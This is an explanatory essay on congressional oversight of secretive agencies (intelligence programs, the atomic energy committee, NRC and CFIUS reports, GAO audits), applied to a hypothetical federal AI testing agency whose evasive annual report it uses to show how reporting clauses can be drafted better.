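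The study came too late to end the program. Press reports about the prisons, a 2005 law on the treatment of detainees and a 2006 Supreme Court ruling had already restricted it. In 2008, when many more members knew about the techniques, Congress passed a bill to ban them, but President Bush vetoed it. President Obama ended the program by executive order in January 2009. The study helped turn that order into law in 2015, when Congress limited all government interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual.

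The study's summary was also slow to reach the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Perspectives on the Senate Select Committee* (2015) records that the committee approved the study in December 2012 and the CIA replied in June 2013. In April 2014 the committee voted to ask the president to declassify the summary, rather than use its own power to release secrets. The summary was published that December.

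### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress had once created a much stronger overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to make nuclear weapons and develop nuclear power, and it created the committee, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed," a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's work on nuclear weapons.

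Unlike other joint committees, this one could send bills to both chambers, so it had no rival committee with its own experts and its own version of a bill. It hired a professional staff, borrowed scientists from the government's laboratories and eventually had to authorize the commission's budget every year. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

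The committee's best-known safety achievement began in late 1960, when several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a young American sentry to stop an unauthorized takeoff. Agnew realized that a lock inside the weapon could be a better safeguard, and engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, showed the committee how one might work. The committee reported its concerns to President Kennedy early in 1961. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

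An ordinary briefing would probably not have led to this. The Defense Department could have truthfully told members that an American guarded every bomb. Members had to see the guard to understand how little security this provided, and they needed a physicist to tell them that better security was possible.

The committee could also make trouble for officials who kept information from it. In the 1950s Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired it for a time, repeatedly accused the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, of withholding information. When President Eisenhower nominated Strauss to be commerce secretary, Anderson led the opposition, and in 1959 the Senate rejected him. The committee's legal right to information was much the same as the one the intelligence committees have today, but officials had more reason to respect it because the committee's members could hurt their budgets and careers.

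But the committee wanted nuclear power to succeed. Several leading members came from states with big nuclear sites, including Anderson of New Mexico, home of Los Alamos. The committee urged the commission to build reactors faster, and in 1957 it wrote a law that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Members could reasonably think that the country needed nuclear power and that no company would build a reactor without such a cap. But it was hard for the same people to look for reasons to slow down.

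This became a problem when the cap came up for renewal. In 1964 and 1965, scientists at the Brookhaven laboratory drafted a new estimate of the damage a reactor accident could do. Their drafts suggested that the worst case might kill 45,000 people, compared with 3,400 in a study published in 1957. The commission did not publish the new figures. It told the committee in a letter that accidents had become less likely but that their consequences could be worse than the earlier study had found. Congress renewed the cap in 1965, and the public did not see the working papers until 1973.

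The committee had every advantage the intelligence committees lacked in the interrogation case, and it had received a warning. It could have called in the scientists and published what they said. By the early 1970s critics complained that both the commission and the committee were promoting an industry whose safety they were supposed to ensure. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving responsibility for safety to a separate regulator. In 1977 Congress took away the committee's power over bills, divided its work among other committees and abolished it.

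### What separated success from failure

| Program | Who in Congress knew the details | Who checked the agency's account | What brought change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone records | Four committees; others could see a short paper or attend a briefing | A secret court; after the leak, an oversight board | A leak, a lawsuit and a new law |
| Email records | The same | Two senators who asked for evidence | The agency ended it |
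| CIA interrogation | Committee leaders until September 2006 | Committee staff, but only years later | Press reports, a court and a new president |
| Bombs in Europe | One committee | Its members and a physicist, in person | The committee's report and a president's order |
| Reactor accidents | One committee, in general terms | Nobody outside the commission | Little until the 1970s |

Letting more members read secret reports helped less than one might expect. The atomic energy committee had only 18 members, while every member of Congress was supposed to be able to read the 2009 paper on telephone surveillance. Broad access matters most when Congress has to vote, because 18 well-informed members cannot pass a law alone. It does less to help Congress discover that something is wrong, because a hundred people who read the same misleading paper will probably all be misled.

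To discover a problem, members needed a way to check the agency's account. In every example where Congress or a reviewer learned something important, somebody went beyond the briefing and examined the interrogators' cables, the evidence for the email program or the bomb on the runway. Expert staff were valuable mainly because they knew where to look and could understand what they found. An AI agency's classified report would be easier to trust if the committee could send a cleared specialist to read the test logs, choose a few results and ask to see those tests rerun.

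Members also needed some power over the agency. The leaders the CIA briefed before 2006 could object, but they could not easily cut off the program's money without explaining why to colleagues who did not know it existed. The atomic energy committee could cut off funding as part of its normal work.

The reactor case suggests that none of this is enough if the overseers do not want to find a problem. If Congress created a similar committee for AI, with engineers on staff and the right to see every classified test, its members would probably include people from states with many AI companies and data centers, and people who want above all to stay ahead of China. They would be well placed to notice a badly designed safety test, but they might hesitate to publicize a result that could delay an American model. A second committee with different members, or an auditor independent of both committees,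 would reduce this danger, but would make oversight somewhat slower and less secret.

### The corrections nobody sees

Defenders of secret oversight can reasonably reply that its failures are more visible than its successes. If an official admits a problem in a closed briefing, a senator objects and the agency fixes it, nobody outside hears about it, but somebody may leak a bad failure, which journalists, courts and historians then spend years on. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the judges quoted President Obama's remark that in intelligence work "success is unreported," which is also true of overseeing that work.

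This could greatly distort the record. Suppose that committees quietly solve 80 of 100 problems and fail to solve 20. If one in 20 solutions and half of the failures become public, outsiders will know of four successes and ten failures. They will conclude that secret oversight usually fails, although it succeeded four times out of five.

The email program is one of the few cases of a correction made in secret that outsiders can examine. The public learned what had happened only because the Snowden leak led officials to discuss the program openly in 2013. Without the leak, outsiders would probably still not count it as a success.

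However, secrecy also hides failures. By 2012 the telephone program had been running for over a decade, but nobody outside the government could have counted it as a failure, and other programs like it may still be secret. So the bias is a reason to doubt any failure rate based on famous scandals, but it is not evidence that the true rate is low. Defenders who cite unseen successes ask the public to trust the same officials and committees whose performance is in question.

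Congress could make secret reporting easier to judge without revealing current secrets. Each year, a committee could publish how many problems agencies reported to it, how many it found itself and how many the agencies had fixed. It could also release cases after a few years, when details such as an AI model's test score would be of little use to an enemy. Outsiders would still have to trust the committee's counts, but they could see whether it ever found problems that the agencies had not reported.

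## How annual public reports are produced and used

Outsiders can check a public report against what they already know, which they cannot do with a classified briefing. But if Congress words the reporting requirement vaguely, an agency can comply with the law while telling readers almost nothing.

### From clause to hearing

A mandated report starts as a clause in a bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), most clauses specify what information Congress wants, who must send it, who receives it, when it is due, and whether the duty repeats. Some list every item in detail, while others ask only for a "status update." According to Marchsteiner's *Strategies for Identifying Reporting Requirements and Submitted Reporting to Congress* (2021), agencies often comply with requirements in a committee's report on a bill to stay on good terms with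 the committee, even though such requirements, unlike those in a statute, are not binding.

The choice of recipient affects which committees see a report. A report addressed to Congress as a whole generally goes to one committee in each chamber, so one on AI and biological weapons might reach the science committee but not the health committee.

Agencies usually draft and clear their reports out of public view, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian uses of radioactive material, publishes much of its paperwork. By law it must report "abnormal occurrences," unplanned events that it considers significant for public health or safety. Each report must give the date and place, the probable consequences, the cause, and any action to prevent a repeat, according to FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 5848*.

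The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for fiscal year 2025 in June 2026, more than eight months after the fiscal year ended on September 30. Sixteen officials signed off on the draft between December 29 and March 5, including a lawyer, the head of public affairs and the heads of four regional offices. The five commissioners voted in late March, and the agency's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) dates their decision to April 15.

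The explanation for one delay changed slightly between the NRC's draft and published reports. In May 2023 a Kansas City hospital gave radioactive iodine to a cancer patient it later learned was pregnant. The hospital told the NRC that July and the NRC inspected, but nobody identified the event as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. King (2026), in a staff paper also titled *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, blamed the delay on "staff oversight." The same words appear in Commissioner Wright's edited copy of the draft report, but not in the published version. Little was lost, because the published report still gives both dates and describes the steps the staff took to avoid another delay. Outsiders can see the change only because the NRC releases its commissioners' votes and edits soon after it writes to Congress.

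A draft from CAISI would probably pass through NIST, the Commerce Department and perhaps the White House budget office. These offices do not normally publish earlier drafts, so a reader could not tell whether someone had removed an admission of fault.

The Congressional Record lists the report when it reaches the House and Senate, usually with only a general description of its subject (Law Library of Congress, 2024). Committee staff can use it to prepare questions for a hearing. Appropriators often require a plan before an agency may spend certain funds, which makes the report a condition on the budget.

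### Thousands of reports and no complete list

The Congressional Research Service found 3,359 reporting requirements in the laws Congress passed in 2017 and 2018. Four large spending and defense acts contained more than half of them. Agencies send Congress thousands of reports a year, according to *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* (Young and Halpern, 2023).

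There is no reliable count of how many reports arrive late or never, because Congress has no complete list of the reports it has ordered or received. Some deadlines also depend on events Congress may not know about. If an official must report within 30 days of waiving a rule, a committee that has not heard of the waiver cannot tell that the report is late.

Congress has tried several times to reduce the number of reports it requires. Its best-known attempt is the Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995. Senator Carl Levin told the Senate that the bill would eliminate or modify over 200 reporting requirements, according to the Congressional Record. The act also set an expiry date for the regular reports on a list the House Clerk drew up in 1993. Congress exempted reports by inspectors general and 32 other provisions, including those on human rights abroad and on sending troops into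 hostilities. When the expiry took effect in May 2000, some 500 reports ended, according to *Sources for Finding Mandated Reports to Congress by U.S. Federal Agencies*, a guide by LLSDC, a group of law librarians in Washington. Many of the original clauses remain in law, so a statute can appear to require a report that no agency has to submit any more.

This method has some merit, because a report survived only if somebody cared enough to save it. But it favors reports with organized readers. Patients who might one day receive the wrong dose of radiation have no lobby, and the same act cut the NRC's abnormal occurrence report, which covers such errors, from quarterly to annual.

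The executive branch also influences which reports end. After the 1995 act, the president gave Congress a list of more than 400 reports he considered unnecessary or wasteful. A 1998 law eliminated 120 requirements and modified 11, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Unnecessary or Wasteful Reports to Congress*. Agencies still propose reports to drop, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews the proposals and may change them to fit the president's policies, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Some of these reports surely waste time, but agencies also have a reason to propose dropping reports that embarrass them.

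Under the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act of December 2022, an agency that sends a report to Congress must give a copy to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) between 30 and 60 days later, and the GPO posts it online. After that, the agency generally cannot change or remove the report unless Congress passes a joint resolution. The GPO had received 128 reports when the website opened in December 2023. By October 2024 it had more than 500 from over 75 agencies, according to its *GPO Quadruples the Number of Congressionally Mandated Reports Since Launch* (2024).

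The website has far fewer reports than the thousands that agencies send to Congress each year, though the law may permit many of the omissions. The act exempts intelligence agencies, reports on information security, and any report that must go to the intelligence, armed services, appropriations or foreign affairs committees. Each agency decides whether its report is exempt. A committee's chair can also keep a report off the website by sending a letter, but the letter becomes public.

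The exemption for certain committees could keep some AI reports offline. If a new law required CAISI to send an annual report to the Senate Commerce Committee, the report would normally be posted online. If somebody added the Armed Services Committee as a recipient, perhaps for good reasons, the duty to post it would disappear. A drafter who wants the public to read the report should therefore require publication in the reporting clause.

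### Four reports in other fields

The NRC's report for 2025 describes nine events, none of them at a nuclear power plant. The entries are short and specific. At a Curium plant in Noblesville, Indiana, two workers took a bucket of radioactive waste out of its shielding, set it on the floor and worked near it for about 20 minutes. A colleague then checked the space and found that the radiation at the bucket was too high for the instrument to measure. The entry lists poor surveys, poor labeling and weak supervision as causes, and describes how the company changed its procedures. Because the entry identifies the plant, a member of Congress could call its manager directly.

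The report's clearest recent effect was on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) itself. The staff now plans to check its database more often and screen it more carefully, because two events from 2023 had gone unrecognized for about two years.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. Congress gets the committee's annual report first, and the public then gets an unclassified version without company names, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains. The public version lists 347 filings for 2025, up from 325 in 2024. Companies can file either a full notice or a shorter declaration, and Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes that the whole increase came from declarations. Full notices fell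 from 209 to 207. Of the 207 notices, 114 went on to a longer investigation, according to MyChesCo's *CFIUS Handles 347 Filings as Foreign Deal Scrutiny Stays High*.

These figures help companies plan deals and help Congress decide how many staff CFIUS needs. Growing caseloads probably helped persuade Congress to give CFIUS more money and wider powers in 2018, though worries about Chinese investment mattered more. The public cannot use the figures to judge whether CFIUS stopped the right deals, because that requires knowing what the deals were, and only the classified version could provide this.

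Yearly statistics on surveillance can be correct and still mislead. The Justice Department told Congress that the secret surveillance court had approved 21 applications for business records in 2009 and 212 in 2012. A few of the resulting orders covered the telephone records of most of the country, which nobody could have guessed from these totals. Orders were the wrong unit to count, because one order could cover one person or many millions.

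The USA Freedom Act of 2015 required fuller statistics, and the Director of National Intelligence began publishing counts of targets and records. For 2018, under the narrower program that replaced bulk collection, the director reported 11 targets and more than 434 million call records. Readers can see that the gap between these figures needs explaining. Later reports counted the FBI's searches for information about Americans in data collected from foreign targets, which reached as many as 3.4 million in the year to November 2021. Critics often cited that figure when the law authorizing this collection came up for renewal, and in 2024 Congress renewed it with tighter limits on the FBI's searches.

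The Pentagon's test office reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 because the military services had been testing their own weapons too gently. Its director sends the annual report to Congress and the Secretary of Defense at the same time, so the secretary can comment on it but cannot approve it first. The report includes the office's judgment of each weapon, not just a count of tests. For example, the office doubted for years that the Navy's littoral combat ship could survive a serious fight. In 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel stopped negotiations to buy more than 32 of the ships and raised similar doubts, although cost and strategy also influenced his decision.

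In early 2022 the office moved some of its findings into a restricted edition available to Congress but not the public. It marked them "controlled unclassified information," a label for material that the government considers sensitive but not secret enough to classify. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained the restricted pages on the F-35 fighter and published details from them. It complained that the office was hiding the kind of problem it had openly described in earlier years. The office had reason to worry that an enemy could use a list of the fighter's weaknesses, but the list is also useful to taxpayers, and the label made it easy to withhold merely embarrassing flaws along with dangerous ones.

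Officials could likewise put some findings from a CAISI report in a restricted edition. A finding about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, for example, would often be sensitive but not classified, so they could restrict it without going through the classification rules.

### What makes a report informative

Fixed definitions are the most important feature, because an agency that can decide afterwards what counts as a failure can always report few of them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Abnormal Occurrence Reporting* (2025) sets out mostly numerical criteria. For example, an unintended dose of 50 millisieverts to a fetus meets the threshold. The commission tells the public before it changes the criteria. It proposed its latest revision in 2023, allowed 90 days for comments, and received none.

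Even good definitions can leave an agency with a conflict of interest. One of the NRC's criteria covers reactor events with at least a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the core. The NRC also judges its own performance by the number of these events, with a target of zero. The staff who estimate the probability therefore work for an agency that looks better if the estimate falls below that threshold.

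The counts must also be comparable across years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported 14 abnormal occurrences for 2003 and nine for 2025, but this doesn't show that safety improved by a third, because the criteria have changed and at least three of the nine events happened in 2023. The government's count of FBI searches was easier to compare. When the government adopted a new way of counting them, it also recalculated the previous year's figure, which fell from 3.4 million to about 3 million. The following year's figure was about 119,000, so readers could see that the new method did not cause most of the drop.

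A public report is more useful when it names the companies that failed than when it only counts failures, because outsiders can check a named case. A journalist can ask Curium's workers whether the new procedures exist, but cannot do the same for an anonymous CFIUS filing. However, naming companies may make them less willing to report problems or, as with CAISI's testing, to cooperate at all. A fair compromise might be to name a company only after it has had time to fix the problem.

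When an agency withholds something, it should give the reason. One of the NRC's nine entries concerns an unnamed hospital in an unnamed city in New York. A footnote in another commissioner's draft of the *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* explains that the state health department withheld the name and cited a section of state law. Readers who think this is a bad reason can look up the section and ask the legislature to change it.

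Finally, missing a deadline should have a consequence. In the defense act for 2018, Congress barred the Army from spending more than half of its money for upgrading M113 armored vehicles until it submitted a strategy for the upgrades. Doing the same to CAISI would work poorly, because withholding money from its small budget would mainly stop it from testing models. Congress could instead withhold part of the money for the Commerce Secretary's own office, where clearance delays are more likely to happen.

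Deadlines tend to loosen when there is no consequence for missing them. The law requires the NRC to publicize the date, place and likely consequences of an abnormal occurrence within 15 days of learning about it. The NRC's policy statement describes this as a duty to distribute the annual report within 15 days of publishing it to Congress, which is far easier to meet. The NRC does publish many event records during the year, so the practical harm may be modest.

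### Five lines for a report on frontier models

Congress could order CAISI to publish each year how many frontier models it tested, how much access it had to them before release, how many crossed a danger threshold, what happened to its serious findings, and how many findings it withheld and why. All of these are measurable, and they sound reasonable.

In a hypothetical year, companies release ten frontier models. CAISI tests seven, but only four before release. Three developers give it 30 days and the fourth gives it two days. CAISI makes six serious findings, including the one in the shelved memo about water utilities. It could then use a generous definition of "model" and a new threshold to write the following report.

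| What Congress asks for | What CAISI writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | "We tested 21 models." | It counted three versions of each of seven models |
| Access before release | "Access averaged 23 days." | One developer gave two days, and six models had no testing before release |
| Models over the danger threshold | "No model exceeded the threshold." | Three did, until CAISI raised the threshold in June |
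| Outcome of serious findings | "We reviewed all six and took appropriate action." | Developers fixed two problems, and nobody warned the water utilities |
| Findings withheld, with reasons | "We withheld five, consistent with applicable law." | The law required secrecy for two, and officials preferred it for three |

Most of this is defensible as a matter of wording, and a busy senator would probably find it reassuring.

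Better drafting would help with every line. For the first two lines, the law could require a list of every model above a set amount of computing power that companies released that year, with the number of days CAISI had each one before release, even if that number is zero. The list should also describe the kind of access CAISI had, because testers who get only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, may miss what it can do without them.

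For the third line, CAISI should apply the threshold in force in January to the whole year. If it adopts a new threshold, it should also give a second count using that one. It should also publish how much effort it put into each test, because a model can stay under a danger threshold either because it is safe or because only a few people tested it briefly, and the count alone doesn't show which.

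The fourth line needs set categories, such as "fixed before release," "fixed after release," "not fixed" and "developer not told," along with the number of days each step took. The categories would exclude vague terms such as "appropriate action." For the fifth line, CAISI could count withheld findings separately by reason and give a date for reviewing each decision to withhold. An unpatched flaw might need a few months of secrecy. If officials withheld a finding only because they preferred not to publish it, they would have to list that as the reason.

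Careful drafting cannot account for a finding that CAISI never counts. If the director decides that the memo about water utilities describes a routine result, the report will list five serious findings instead of six and still match CAISI's own records. This can happen without bad intent. In the Kansas City case, the NRC had all the facts for two years before anyone recognized what they meant. A public report therefore needs an outside check against the test records as much as a classified one does. Congress has sometimes arranged for an outsider to review what an agency sends it. In 2018, it told the Transportation Security Administration to send its strategy for certain inspectors to GAO as well as to Congress, and gave GAO 180 days to review it.

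## How a GAO audit works

GAO can provide the outside check that agencies' own reports need. Its auditors do not work for the president or the agency they audit, and they can compare what the agency tells Congress with the agency's files.

Congress created GAO in 1921. In fiscal year 2025 it had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time employees and committed about $930 million, according to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. That is more than 90 times CAISI's budget, but GAO has to cover the whole federal government with it.

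Two laws give GAO most of its authority to audit. Section 712 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1921, lets it investigate how agencies receive and spend public money. Section 717, from 1970, lets it evaluate the results of programs the government carries out under existing law. Under either section, GAO would be evaluating CAISI, not the AI developers. It could use section 712 to check whether CAISI spent its $10 million lawfully, and section 717 to check whether CAISI's tests led to any fixes.

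GAO begins an evaluation under section 717 when either chamber orders it, a committee with jurisdiction requests it, or the Comptroller General initiates it. The Comptroller General heads GAO for a single 15-year term. In fiscal year 2025, only 4 percent of GAO's audit effort went to work the Comptroller General had initiated, so GAO will probably not look for a problem with AI testing unless a member of Congress asks about it.

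### Who gets an audit

GAO received 538 requests and new mandates that year, so it had to rank them. Its rules for dealing with Congress, last updated in 2017, give top priority to mandates, which are reviews required by a law, resolution or committee report. Requests from party and committee leaders come next, followed by requests from individual members. GAO may refuse a request if it lacks the staff.

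The rules give a committee's ranking member, who leads its minority party, the same priority as the chair. This gives the minority unusual power, since it generally cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena. A ranking member can start an audit of CAISI without the majority's consent, get briefings during the work and see the draft. Other members can join the request only if the original requester agrees. The requester can also delay publication by up to 30 days, for instance to release the report just before a hearing.

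However, only a chair can ask GAO to testify, so the minority may get a damning report but no hearing on it. The equal ranking also depends on GAO's own rules. Section 717 mentions requests from committees, not from their minority leaders, so a new Comptroller General could probably make the rules less generous to the minority.

### An audit of the shelved memo

Suppose that in June, a month after the developer released its model, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee learns that CAISI knew about the danger to water utilities. She writes to the Comptroller General to request an audit. GAO normally replies within 10 business days, and if it accepts, it estimates when staff will be free. In this case, a team starts in September.

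The team first has to turn the senator's complaint into questions it can answer with evidence, such as how many serious findings CAISI made in two years and what happened to each. According to GAO's *The Report Process*, designing an audit typically takes about three months.

The auditors start their fieldwork in December. They interview the testing team and the director, read the files, and check whether CAISI followed its own rules. The senator can ask for preliminary results at any time, and probably should, because they may be useful long before the report is ready.

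The following August, the auditors meet CAISI officials to check their facts and then send a draft to the Commerce Department. The department normally has up to 30 days to comment. It can correct errors and dispute the conclusions, but it cannot rewrite them. GAO publishes the substance of the department's comments along with a reply. If the draft contains national security information, officials also review it to identify which parts must stay secret.

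GAO usually publishes about two weeks after it receives the comments. The senator's report would therefore come out in early October, or in November if she delayed it, at least 19 months after the testing team wrote its memo. A mandated study would become public as soon as GAO issued it.

The length of the fieldwork in this example is invented, and GAO's outline doesn't give a typical total length for an audit. Design, comments and publication alone take four or five months, so a substantial audit seems likely to take a year or more. Some take much longer. For example, a Senate committee report in 2024 ordered a review of how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI rules, and GAO published the review in October 2026.

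GAO's timeliness score does not measure how quickly it completes audits. The score comes from a survey of congressional staff about whether products arrived on time, and a two-year audit is on time if the committee expected it to take two years. Few staff respond to the survey. In fiscal year 2025, 98 percent of those who answered the question agreed that their product had arrived on time, but only about 2 percent of those who received the survey responded.

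Congress can get help faster by asking GAO for technical assistance instead of a new investigation. GAO provided this assistance more than 640 times that year, including briefings on earlier work, data analysis and comments on bills. It does not require a written request for jobs of five staff days or less. A senator drafting a clause on AI testing could get useful advice this way.

### Other products

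GAO would call the audit of the shelved memo a performance audit. It also makes several other products that could be useful for AI.

| Product | What GAO does | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | Explains a technology and sets out policy options | Compare ways of testing models for biological dangers |
| Covert test | Has its staff pose as ordinary applicants or users | Report a plausible but invented danger to CAISI and see who responds |
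| High-Risk List | Every two years, names areas of government with serious weaknesses | Add federal oversight of AI |
| Legal decision | Judges whether an agency followed the law on spending | Examine whether the White House unlawfully withheld CAISI's money |
| Classified or restricted report | Gives secret or sensitive findings to readers with access, sometimes with a public version | Review the NSA's tests |

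A covert test is the best way to find out what an agency does when it does not know anyone is watching. GAO can skip the comment stage if showing officials a draft would compromise the results. A technology assessment suits unsettled questions better, because it can compare several policies without recommending one.

The High-Risk List had 38 areas in 2025. AI was not one of them, although several, such as cybersecurity, overlap with it. GAO has removed 29 areas since it started the list in 1990, but the Pentagon's weapons purchases have been on it from the beginning.

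GAO publishes no report on some of its most secret work. For example, it briefs the defense committees orally on highly classified aircraft, missiles and space programs. GAO says one such assessment saved about $4 billion because the Pentagon acted on its warnings about a program's cost and schedule, but outsiders cannot check this.

### After the report

GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025. In the invented case, GAO might recommend that CAISI's director name an official to follow up every serious finding and set a deadline for warning anyone at risk.

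GAO cannot order the director to do this. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model, punish an official who ignores its advice, or make CAISI warn a utility. The Comptroller General can sue if a president unlawfully withholds money that Congress approved, but a judge would have to order its release.

Section 720 of title 31 requires the head of the agency to send a written statement, within 180 days of the report, on what the agency has done about the recommendations. The statement goes to the committees that oversee the program, the two committees that oversee government operations, and GAO. The agency must also send one to the appropriations committees with its first budget request after the 180 days. The head may write that the agency disagrees and will do nothing, but the statement still gives a committee something specific to ask about.

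After an audit, GAO staff check on each recommendation at least once a year and post its status in a public database. To close a recommendation as implemented, they need documents or other evidence of what the agency did, and a senior executive must review their decision. GAO also writes to the heads of most large agencies each year about the recommendations it considers most urgent.

### What the implementation rate measures

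In fiscal year 2024, GAO reported that agencies had implemented 70 percent of the recommendations it had made four years earlier, the lowest rate since at least 2020. GAO then began measuring the rate after five years instead of four, and it reported 77 percent for fiscal year 2025.

Both figures describe the recommendations GAO made in fiscal year 2020, measured after four years and again after five, so the increase does not show a recovery. GAO explained that problems now often involve several agencies and take longer to fix. That is a fair reason to add a five-year rate, but it would have been better to keep publishing the four-year rate too. Without it, readers cannot tell whether agencies have been quicker or slower to carry out the recommendations from 2021.

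Readers may also see a figure of 77 percent for GAO's recommendations on duplication and waste. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* shows that this figure includes recommendations that agencies or Congress have only partly carried out. They have fully carried out 72 percent.

In its main rate, GAO gives no credit for partial implementation, but it weights every recommendation equally. In 2020 GAO advised the federal disaster agency to include instructions for reporting fraud in a guide to one of its grant programs, and the agency had done so by January 2025. That change was worthwhile, but it counts as much in the rate as reorganizing the cleanup of a nuclear site.

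An agency can accept the easy recommendations, reject the hard ones and still score well. If GAO gave CAISI nine recommendations about keeping better records and one about warning companies in danger, CAISI could follow the first nine, ignore the last and score 90 percent. GAO also tries to make recommendations that are "specific, feasible, and cost effective." This is sensible, but GAO may leave out some of the changes that would matter most because they seem too difficult.

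An agency can also carry out a recommendation without reducing the risk behind it. GAO has made more than 4,000 recommendations on cybersecurity since 2010, and agencies had implemented about 84 percent of them by August 2025. Yet cybersecurity has been on GAO's High-Risk List since 1997. The government might be much worse off without GAO's advice, because attackers have improved too, but the implementation rate doesn't measure that. The problem is worse for AI, because an agency could carry out every recommendation from a two-year-old audit and still be unprepared for the newest models.

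The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress should conduct oversight of GAO during its leadership transition* makes a similar complaint about improper payments, which an agency either should not have made or made in the wrong amount. Congress told GAO in 2022 to report on these payments every quarter, but they have still totaled nearly $1 trillion over four years. The foundation wants Congress to ask GAO for its best recommendation for stopping them. Committees could usefully make the same request about AI, because one important recommendation is easier to enforce than 35 minor ones.

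### Savings

GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in fiscal year 2025, or about $68 for every dollar spent on the agency. The ten-year average return is $116 per dollar. The benefits since 2002 total about $1.51 trillion.

The savings estimates usually come from the agency concerned, a congressional committee or the Congressional Budget Office. GAO has to document that its work helped cause the saving, and it can generally count up to five years of savings from one change. These safeguards are reasonable, but GAO still decides how much credit it deserves. About half of the year's benefits came from two changes. Screening out bad applications for pandemic loans saved $16.6 billion, and changing how the government calculates the cost of some Medicaid programs saved $15.7 billion.

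Savings are a poor way to judge an audit of AI safety. If GAO persuaded CAISI to warn the water utilities and this prevented an attack, nobody could say what the attack would have cost. GAO acknowledges that many benefits, such as better national security, cannot be credibly expressed in dollars. It counts these separately as "other benefits" and recorded 1,295 of them in 2025, nearly half in public safety and security. The count does not weight benefits by importance, so the warning would count the same as longer opening hours at a student loan call center.

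### Why agencies listen

GAO's advice has the most effect when someone with more power acts on it. The appropriations committees are probably its most useful allies, because they can cut a program's funding even if the agency disagrees with GAO. In May 2024 GAO reported that the Navy had started building a new frigate before finishing the design, which had delayed the first ships. Two months later it gave congressional staff a fact sheet on the Navy's plan to buy a seventh ship. In March 2025 Congress gave the program about $1 billion less than it had requested, which is the price of one ship.

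Hearings also add weight to GAO's findings, but its senior staff testified 46 times in fiscal year 2025, compared with 72 times in 2022. GAO attributes the drop partly to committees holding fewer hearings. Members and witnesses cited its work in more than 185 other hearings in fiscal year 2025, so counting only testimonies understates its influence.

Publicity helps because most GAO reports are free online and written for readers outside the agency. If GAO finds that nobody followed up on CAISI's warnings, a reporter can quote that finding without proving it independently. Officials know this, and some fix problems while the auditors are still asking about them.

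If an agency keeps refusing, GAO can ask Congress to require the change by law. In its October 2026 report on the Pentagon, for example, GAO suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. But Congress does not always follow GAO's advice. In March 2025, 272 of the more than 1,100 suggestions GAO had made to Congress since 2000 were still open.

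### GAO's leadership and budget

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on December 29, 2025. There was no sign of a permanent replacement at the time, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). Dodaro had chosen Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, to take over. GAO (2026) lists her as acting Comptroller General from December 30 until the Senate confirms a successor.

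By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends candidates to lead GAO, the president nominates one person, and the Senate votes. The commission's last search took more than a year. This time its members had 24 hours to find candidates, Heckman (2026) reported in *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader*, and senior Democrats called the process a "sham."

On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, to head GAO. The two offices have been fighting over whether the president may withhold money that Congress has approved. In September, GAO found that the administration had broken the law by canceling $810 million in spending. The budget director, Russ Vought, responded by calling GAO "hyper partisan," according to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. The administration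 argues that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, has no authority over the executive branch.

Ueland told senators he was not "a plant" and promised to oversee the administration, Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *‘I’m not here as a plant.’* He worked for Senate leaders and the Senate Budget Committee for years, so he knows what Congress needs from an auditor. Once he is confirmed, only Congress can remove him, according to CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard*. But he would be auditing policies that he helped carry out, and he could stay in office until 2041.

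A Senate committee advanced Ueland's nomination on December 1, in a vote that Litman (2026) reports as 8 to 7 along party lines. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept Ueland out of a group vote on several nominees, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). On December 4, Tillis refused to let the Senate speed up the nomination, according to *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (Raw Story, 2026). The nomination was still unresolved that day.

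In June 2025 House appropriators voted to cut GAO's budget by 48 percent, while Dodaro had asked for an increase to $933 million, MeriTalk reported. Senate appropriators wanted to keep the budget at $811.9 million, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025), and in November Congress settled on about that amount. GAO had committed more than that in fiscal year 2025, probably by using money left over from earlier years, so it may still have to shrink.

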